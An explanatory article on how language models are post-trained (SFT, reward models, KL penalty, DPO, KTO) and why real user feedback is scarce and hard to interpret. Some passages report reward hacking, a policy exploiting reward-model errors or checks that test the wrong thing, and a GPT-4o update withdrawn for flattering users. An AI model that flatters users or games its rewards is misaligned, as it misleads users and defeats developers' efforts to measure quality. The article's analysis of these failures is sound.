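# Tuning language models toward what users want, and why real user feedback is scarce and hard to interpret

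## The three phases of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes the start of a passage and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It produces text by picking a token, appending it and repeating the calculation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, but a network trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on evidence of which answers people prefer. Users seldom tell developers what they prefer, and their clicks, copied passages and follow-up questions are hard to interpret.

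*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a language model into pre-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and alignment. The pattern goes back to InstructGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2022. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the InstructGPT procedure as the canonical recipe, but Lambert starts counting after pre-training and gets three phases by splitting alignment in two.

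### Pre-training

Pre-training uses trillions of tokens of text, most of it scraped from the internet. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents each training stage of Instella-MoE, a fully open model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and science. Nobody has to label this text, because the correct prediction at every position is simply the next token.

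The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, apply this to a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$. Written out, the product is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}),$$

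where $y_1$ is the first token of the response, $y_2$ the second and so on, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pre-training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$ over the actual next tokens. This quantity, the cross-entropy loss, is zero for a token to which the model gave probability 1 and about 4.6 for one to which it gave probability 0.01. Instella-MoE's loss fell to roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 per cent for the token that really came next.

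To predict text well, a model needs grammar, facts and some ability to follow an argument, but it doesn't need to answer anyone. The result is a base model, which continues its input. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may follow it with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists.

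If a tenant asks a base model, "Help me write an email to my landlord, who is keeping my deposit," the model might not write the email. It might instead continue the tenant's message with "I moved out in June and have heard nothing since. Has anyone else been through this?" On the web, a sentence like the tenant's often opens a forum post, so this is a good prediction of the text that comes next.

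### Supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, developers assemble prompts with good responses and train the base model to reproduce the responses. The loss is the same as before but is computed only on the response, so the model uses the prompt as context without learning to write it.

Eiras and colleagues described the SFT data of 2024 as small and high-quality. They cited the developers of Llama 2, who got better results after replacing millions of third-party examples with fewer of their own. More recent collections can be very large. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) fine-tuned an open base model of 106 billion parameters on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. They commissioned no new human writing, and several of the datasets contain responses that other language models generated. General chat made up 17.7 per cent of the examples, and general agent tasks,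 in which a model uses tools, made up 39.6 per cent.

After SFT, the model responds to the landlord prompt with an email that has a greeting, a polite request for the money and a closing line, because the responses in its training data looked like that. The email may also be long, vague about the amount and oddly apologetic. Three weaknesses of imitation help explain why more examples do not reliably fix these problems.

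A request of this kind has hundreds of good answers, and the dataset contains one or a few of them. The loss measures how much probability the model gives to the recorded wording. A better letter that is worded differently gets no credit. A wrong sum in the second line may raise the loss no more than an unexpected greeting would. The loss can therefore keep falling after the answers stop improving, as it did in the Rufus-Air run. Chang and colleagues trained for three passes over their data. The loss fell to 0.42 by the end of the first pass and to 0.34 by the end of the third, but scores on held-out tests of mathematics, science and instruction following leveled off during the first pass. They continued from a checkpoint saved about halfway through the run.

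People also judge more easily than they write. Most tenants would struggle to write a firm and courteous letter to a landlord, but could quickly say which of two drafts they would rather send. SFT can't use that ability because it requires the finished letter. Verma also concludes that a model trained to imitate can at best equal whoever wrote its examples. That holds as a rule of thumb, but his own measurements suggest that removing the limit may not help much. When he trained models on graded attempts instead, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. At the scale of his runs, the training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

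The remaining weakness of SFT is that it doesn't train the model to recover from its own mistakes. Zhao and colleagues distinguish off-policy learning, in which the training text comes from outside, from on-policy learning, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated. SFT is off-policy. At each position, the model predicts the next token of a response that someone else has written competently up to that point. In use, it has to continue its own text, even after a bad start. If the letter opens with an apology, the most likely continuation is more apology, and by the third sentence the tenant may have conceded the damage. Verma had the same problem with a model he fine-tuned to use a search engine. The training examples showed experts searching again whenever the first results were thin, but the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

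### The alignment phase

"Alignment" has wider meanings in AI research. Here it means only the training after SFT that makes preferred responses more likely. Its data are prompts and judgements of responses, and nobody has to write the ideal response. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, the model, now usually called the policy, generates responses, something gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and training raises the expected score:

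$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \big[\, r(x, y) \,\big].$$

The score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The formula differs from SFT in two ways that help with the weaknesses of imitation. First, the score applies to a whole response, so two very different letters can both score well. Second, the policy itself generates $y$, so a letter that starts badly gets a low score and becomes less likely. DPO in its common form has only the first advantage, because it learns from a fixed set of pairs that other models may have generated.

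OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) describes such a pipeline, in which the company fine-tunes a base model on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models" and then runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says it is difficult to decide which signals to use and how to weight them.

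A well-aligned model usually gives the tenant one of the better letters it can write, such as a short email that states the sum, sets a date for payment and leaves out both the insults and the apology. This phase cannot itself set the standard for "better", because it moves the policy towards whatever the judgements reward.

### Three senses of "what users want"

Suppose the assistant offers the tenant three responses. The first calls the landlord a thief and drafts a furious letter. The second drafts a mild note that apologises for a stain on the carpet. The third asks, before drafting anything, whether she still has the inventory from the day she moved in. Still angry, she gives the furious letter a thumbs-up, but she sends the mild note because a quarrel seems risky. She ignores the question, so she doesn't learn from the inventory that the stain was already there when she arrived. If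 she had known that, she would have chosen the third response over the other two.

Each response is what she wants in a different sense. Her thumbs-up records her approval when she read the response. Copying the note reveals a preference through her behaviour. She would endorse the question about the inventory once informed, but neither of her recorded actions is evidence of that.

Approval is the most direct standard, since the user has answered a question about the response. Behaviour takes more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so people may be more careful with it, but they act on what they know at the time, and the tenant did not know about the inventory. Informed endorsement is closest to what a good adviser would aim for, but nobody observes it, so a developer has to infer it and may end up replacing the user's judgement with its own.

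In practice, tuning is difficult because developers' data covers only the two observable senses. OpenAI compares candidate models in small trials with real users, using thumbs up and down, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. In April 2025 an update to its GPT-4o model did well on such measures, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and fuelled their anger.

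### Pipelines of 2026

Few recent pipelines consist of exactly three phases. Instella-MoE's has seven.

| Stage | Data | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.1 trillion tokens | Prediction of the next token |
| Mid-training | About 100 billion tokens, weighted towards science and reasoning | Prediction of the next token |
| Long-context extension | About 214 billion tokens, including long documents | Prediction of the next token |
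| SFT | About 2.9 million examples | Probability of the recorded response |
| DPO | 150,000 preference pairs | Preferred response over rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,800 prompts with checkable instructions | Score from a program |
| Distillation | The model's own responses | Agreement with two earlier versions of the model |

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another fully open model, has the same order down to the reinforcement learning.

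The first addition is mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, where post-training means everything from SFT onwards. According to *ReMiT* (2026), the data usually shift during mid-training from general web text to a smaller, better mixture rich in code, science and worked reasoning, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls almost to zero. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* that the stage is widely used in state-of-the-art systems.

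Mid-training keeps the objective of pre-training, so one can count it as the end of the first phase, but it blurs the border with the second. The mid-training data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) include several datasets that Nvidia published for post-training, one of them 90.9 billion tokens long. Liu and colleagues put SFT-style material into pre-training itself. A base model that has already seen many instructions with their answers is presumably less likely to turn the tenant's request into a forum post.

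Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a larger change. Developers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The score comes from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one, say, or runs the tests for a piece of code. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt $i$ receives an advantage

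$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The two correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and become more likely, and the two wrong ones get −1 and become less likely. If all four score the same, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. When training Rufus-Air's reasoning on a pool of 121,161 problems, Chang and colleagues therefore discarded groups in which every attempt failed or more than 80 per cent succeeded.

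Using a program to judge answers is attractive because a pleasing style can't sway it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that checkable rewards were chosen over human feedback because every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous check, so there was no need for a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. But a program can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

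None of this is alignment in the narrow sense, because it doesn't use preferences. But it now makes up much of the training after SFT. Rufus-Air, for example, has eight post-training stages. SFT comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages for agents that use general tools, write software or search the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes last. Chang and colleagues ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy can exploit each reward. The reward model used in RLHF is the easiest to exploit, and putting it last shortens the time the policy trains against it. They acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full controlled comparisons.

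They still wanted the preference stage because responses had grown longer in earlier training without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. They took 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, ignored its recorded human choices, and used an openly available reward model to score the policy's new responses, with a penalty for length. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. The other benchmarks they monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. Preference training thus had its effect where intended, although Rufus-Air's win rate on creative writing remained below the 60.3 per cent achieved by the official release built on the same base model.

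However, the same reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met a complicated set of instructions, so the team kept such prompts out of the stage. Results like this help explain why agent developers often skip preference tuning. Verma reports that reasoning and agent projects with a checkable outcome usually go straight from an instruction-following model to reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) likewise starts a short run of RLVR directly from fine-tuned checkpoints. Verma makes an exception for a web agent that deals with users. It gets SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, because it has to be pleasant to use as well as correct.

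The three-phase scheme is therefore out of date as a description of the order of training. Stages can also repeat. By Verma's account, DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice each. The scheme is still right about what different kinds of evidence can teach. A model gets knowledge from raw text and learns the form of an answer from examples, but it needs judgements to learn how to choose between acceptable answers. Programs now make those judgements where there is a right answer, but they can't judge the letter to the landlord. That judgement must come from people or a substitute for them, and recent pipelines rely heavily on substitutes. Rufus-Air's developers collected no new human judgements, and the "preferred" response in each of Instella-MoE's 150,000 pairs is the one that came from the larger of two models.

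## How preferences are turned into training

A preference label can come from a person or from another model, and the training procedure is the same either way. Researchers first developed it with human judges. Christiano and colleagues (2017) used people's judgements to train simple simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models that continued a text in a given style or summarised it, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) focused on summaries. With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended it to the full range of requests its customers sent.

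### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often a candidate's rankings agreed with the researchers' own. Most prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's Playground, a page for experimenting with models. The contractors wrote the rest, which the team needed at the start because customers rarely sent plain instructions to a base model.

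| Step | Training prompts | Source of the prompts | What annotators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 from annotators, 1,430 from customers | Wrote a good response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from annotators, 26,584 from customers | Ranked four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All from customers | Nothing |

The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written responses and then asked annotators to rank responses that mostly came from the fine-tuned models. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36 pairs. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs. In the last step, the policy answered customers' prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. Each policy went through about 256,000 answers, and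 the reward model saved the team from paying annotators to read them.

In the main test, annotators compared responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, annotators chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Part of that margin must come from SFT, since GPT-3 had none. But annotators also preferred InstructGPT in 73.4 per cent of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model that had received only SFT, so training on preferences improved the responses beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

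The last step of tuning the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3. Tuning also made the models worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the last step.

### From choices to scores

An annotator who prefers a firm letter to an apologetic one has not said by how much, and the next annotator may choose differently. To get from such choices to a score, InstructGPT and most later systems use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and that people choose the response with the higher score more often, though not always:

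$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the firm letter has a score of 1.2 and the apologetic one 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so 73 of 100 annotators should choose the firm letter. The probability would be 0.5 if the scores were equal, 0.88 if they differed by 2, and 0.95 if they differed by 3.

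Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and developers have to pick one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the annotators' own written responses averaged zero. A high score means that people would choose a response over others to the same prompt, but the response may still be bad if all the others are bad.

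To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

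If the reward model scores the firm letter 1.2 and the apologetic one 0.2, it gives the firm letter a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, if the annotator chose the firm letter, and $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31, if the annotator chose the apologetic one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability the model gave the letter that was not chosen. It is therefore 0.27 for the expected label, which widens the difference, and 0.73 for the surprising one, which narrows it. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the firm letter, these effects cancel when the difference is about 1.

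The fitted difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that people in the data choose one over the other. These choices are the reward model's only information about quality. If the reward is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the text, fitting it is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun show.

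Pairs from the same ranking share responses, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, each response appeared in up to eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

### The KL penalty

The obvious next step is to raise the expected reward as far as possible, but a policy trained that way would end up putting all its probability on whichever response scores highest. That would cost it all variety. It would also be risky, because the reward model has only seen responses of the kind that annotators ranked, and its scores for very different text are guesses. A policy under pressure to score well will find the guesses that are too generous (a failure known as reward hacking). Developers therefore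 subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after SFT:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

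The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the new one gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence.

One can solve this problem exactly on paper. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses of $\pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - \beta \log (\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))\,]$. Define a new distribution

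$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero, namely $\pi^*$ itself.

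Suppose the model after SFT can write only two letters to the landlord, the apologetic one with probability 0.8 and the firm one with probability 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from their earlier scores of 0.2 and 1.2 gives rewards of 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the apologetic letter's weight stays at 0.8, while the firm letter's becomes $0.2 \times e^{2}$, or 1.48. Dividing by the total gives the firm letter a probability of 0.65. At $\beta = 0.1$, its weight is $0.2 \times e^{10}$, or about 4,405, and its probability exceeds 0.999.

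At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy stops at 0.65 because the net value (reward minus penalty) is higher there, at 0.41, than if it always wrote the firm letter or stayed with the reference policy. Always writing the firm letter would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, for a net value of 0.20. Staying with the reference policy would also give a net value of 0.20, from a reward of 0.20 and no penalty.

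At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy turns annotators' mild collective preference, 73 to 27, into a near-certainty. How much it amplifies their preferences depends on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. The formula also multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response that policy almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common.

In practice nobody can calculate $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approximate it by trial and error with PPO, which caps the size of each change to the probabilities. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02 and applied the penalty at every token. Ouyang and colleagues also tried to reverse the drops in public test scores by raising $\beta$, but this reduced the reward considerably, and scores on two of the tests never fully recovered.

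### Direct preference optimization

PPO is expensive and temperamental. It has to generate text throughout training and needs several large networks at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it by reading the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. If each reward function has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward function. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives that reward:

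$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. In the difference between two rewards it cancels. Now let $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, take the place of $\pi^*$, and let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of a response. Putting $\beta \log \rho_\theta$ into the reward model's loss in place of the reward produces the DPO loss:

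$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big( \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l) \big).$$

We can check this with the two letters. At $\beta = 0.5$, the firm letter's probability rose from 0.2 to 0.65, so its implied reward is $0.5 \log(0.65/0.2)$, or 0.59. The apologetic letter's probability fell from 0.8 to 0.35, which implies a reward of −0.41. The rewards differ by 1, as they should, and $\sigma(1)$ is again 0.73.

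Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The step is large when the implied rewards rank the two responses in the wrong order and small when the order is already right. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO therefore avoids the text generation and most of the extra networks that PPO needs. Training resembles SFT, but with two responses per example and a frozen copy of the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as more stable to train and much simpler to implement.

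DPO also performed well in the original experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO. Human judges comparing the two methods chose DPO's summaries in 58 per cent of cases. The evidence from dialogue is weaker. The only PPO model available for that task did no better than an untuned base model, so Rafailov and colleagues used another method as a rough substitute for PPO. None of their models had more than 6 billion parameters.

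In exchange, the developer can no longer score new responses as they appear. InstructGPT's last step used 31,144 prompts that had no human preference data, because the reward model could score whatever the policy produced. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which may be very different from what the policy now produces. If the pairs came from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the difference.

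The loss also depends only on a difference between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided that the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. The lost probability then goes to text that nobody compared. Training without an explicit reward model can also still optimise too hard against a fallible measure. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in performance late in their dialogue runs and left open whether such over-optimisation caused it.

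### Learning from a thumbs-up

Reward-model training and DPO both need two responses to the same prompt and a choice between them. Users seldom provide that, because they see one response and, if they react at all, click thumbs up or down. The tenant's thumbs-up for the furious letter isn't paired with a rejected response, so neither method can use it directly.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of data. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. According to that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and their sensitivity fades as they move away from it. KTO applies this to a response whose label is simply good or bad. With $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the loss is

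$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the response is good,} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big)\big] & \text{if it is bad.} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally 1. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which the method estimates roughly from other responses in the same batch. It replaces the rejected response in DPO as the point of comparison. Before training, $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and the loss for a good letter is 0.5. If training raises $r_\theta$ to 10 while $z_0$ stays at zero, the loss falls to 0.27, with $\beta$ at 0.1. But if the policy raised $r_\theta$ indiscriminately, for example by favouring every letter that begins in the same way, $z_0$ rises too. Once $z_0$ reaches 10, the loss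 is back at 0.5. To lower the loss, the policy therefore has to learn what distinguishes good responses from the rest.

User feedback is often lopsided, and KTO can compensate by weighting good and bad responses differently. With one good response for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and leaving $\lambda_U$ at 1. In one experiment they discarded 90 per cent of the good responses, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained with KTO on the remaining data still did better than one trained with DPO on all of it. *MR-Align* (2025), which describes a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and notes its robustness to unbalanced labels.

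More surprisingly, KTO matched or beat DPO even on preference pairs, the data DPO is designed for. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters after splitting the pairs into separate good and bad responses for KTO. On a test of school mathematics, changing only the loss from DPO to KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5 per cent. To rule out the possibility that KTO benefited from the pairing, the team also trained a model with KTO on just one response per prompt. GPT-4 preferred this model's output to the reference responses 63.1 per cent of the time, against 60.0 per cent for DPO, although KTO had 72 per cent less data. The uncertainty on each figure is more than 3 points, so KTO matched DPO on this test but did not clearly beat it.

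However, all these labels came from preference datasets, with the winner of each comparison labeled good and the loser bad. The team admits that this is a naive assumption, and it is not how users decide whether to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The experiments show that KTO can learn from labels in the form users provide, but they did not test how well it learns from labels given by actual users.

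DPO and KTO can favour different outputs when people disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the firm letter and 40 per cent the apologetic one, and the reference model still assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best DPO policy writes the firm letter only 36 per cent of the time, so the majority's choice remains the less likely one. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the majority is small and the reference model favours the other choice strongly enough. They consider this a weakness of DPO, and show that KTO with equal weights keeps moving the policy towards the majority's choice. One could also say that the KL penalty is working as intended, since a lower $\beta$ would make the majority's choice the more likely one under DPO too. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories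 of fairness.

In KTO, a response has almost no influence on training when its implied reward is very far above or below the reference point. If a response with a very low implied reward is labelled good, the label may be a misclick, and ignoring it helps. But it may also be the rare example that would have improved the policy most. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend KTO for good-or-bad labels and for noisy or contradictory pairs, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

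Thumbs ratings and comparisons can each provide information that the other doesn't. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) proves this for an idealised problem in which one unknown number determines both the data and the labels, and the labels contain no errors. In one case, quality labels make it possible to estimate the number quickly, while comparisons give no information about it because the same item wins each comparison whatever the number is. In another case, comparisons are more informative. Real users make many errors, but the same reasoning applies. If the tenant gives two letters a thumbs-up, we still don't know which she likes better, and if she only chooses between them, she may be ashamed to send either one.

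### What the fitted reward means when the assumptions fail

A fitted reward is the log-odds of a choice. To interpret it as how much users want a response, we must assume that people share one set of preferences, that labelers choose as other users would, and that they choose the better response. DPO needs the same assumptions because its loss is the reward model's loss in different notation. KTO doesn't use the Bradley-Terry formula, but it still pools everyone's labels and assumes that a response labeled "good" is good.

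People have different preferences. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, even after screening and with written instructions. The Bradley-Terry model treats such disagreement as noise around a common score, which is reasonable if each annotator wavers but wrong if groups of annotators have opposing preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer short letters and would choose one 88 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent prefer long letters just as strongly. Short letters win 58 per cent of the pooled comparisons. The fitted difference in reward is 0.31, which is close to indifference, although no user is indifferent. Training the policy then amplifies this difference. If the policy started out writing both kinds equally often, training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would make 96 per cent of its letters short, and the minority would rarely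 get the long letters it prefers.

With three camps, there may be no sensible score. If one camp ranks three letters A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The model can do no better than give all three the same score. In every such case, the reward reflects the pooled preferences of a group and may not match those of any one member. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a particular group, which their own instructions had helped to shape, and that no system can suit everyone at once. To save money, they had only one annotator label most comparisons, so the data could not show whether people disagreed about a given pair.

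The assumption about who answers is nearly harmless with paid annotators, because they label what the developer assigns to them. Ouyang and colleagues made a small exception and let annotators skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. The assumption matters much more with users, who choose whether to answer. Suppose half of all users prefer short letters and half prefer long ones, but those who prefer short letters are three times as likely to answer when the assistant shows two versions. Short letters then win 75 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted difference is 1.1 when the true difference is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not move it closer to zero.

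Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have the same problem, which can make a good response look bad. If a letter pleases 80 per cent of its readers, but only 1 in 100 satisfied readers clicks thumbs-up while 1 in 20 dissatisfied readers clicks thumbs-down, only 44 per cent of the clicks are positive. KTO's weights can't correct this, because they balance the number of good and bad labels over the whole dataset, while the distortion depends on which users stayed silent about which responses. Correcting it requires an estimate of how likely each user was to react. Without one, the reward measures the preferences of the people who respond, weighted by how readily they respond.

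Finally, people may not choose the better response, because they judge by what they can see, and a reward model learns whatever influenced their choices. Suppose a correct letter is worth 1 point more than a faulty one, but a confident tone is worth 1.5 points to readers who can't check the facts. If only the faulty letter sounds confident, it comes out 0.5 points ahead and wins 62 per cent of comparisons. The reward model fits those choices perfectly, and the alignment phase then trains the policy to write confident, faulty letters.

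When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging because their guidelines told annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters. The preferences of AI judges can also differ from people's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple instruction, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Its judgments came closer to theirs when the instruction also asked for concision.

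Checking the model with new annotators may not expose such errors, because annotators who share a weakness for a certain tone will agree with each other about it. Ouyang and colleagues ran this check and found that people who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Their reward models also predicted the choices of new annotators almost as well as those of annotators they had been trained on, at 69.6 against 72.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the preferences were not peculiar to a few individuals. But the annotators were judging requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what each writer wanted, which a user knows at first hand.

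## Why judgements from real users are scarce

Users rate very few of an assistant's responses, and each rating contains little information. The people who rate also differ from those who don't. Hardly anyone outside the company that runs an assistant can obtain the ratings or the conversations they belong to.

### How few responses users rate

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive one.

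Programmers at Google rated replies a little more often. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied Cider Chat, an assistant inside the company's own programming software. It sampled 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. These developers typed about 36,000 prompts in about 6,300 conversations, and clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 per cent. Those clicks were spread over about 120 conversations, or 2 per cent. The share is higher for conversations because they averaged 5.7 turns and one click counts the whole conversation as rated. Up to 32 per cent of the developers could have rated something, if every rated conversation belonged to a different developer.

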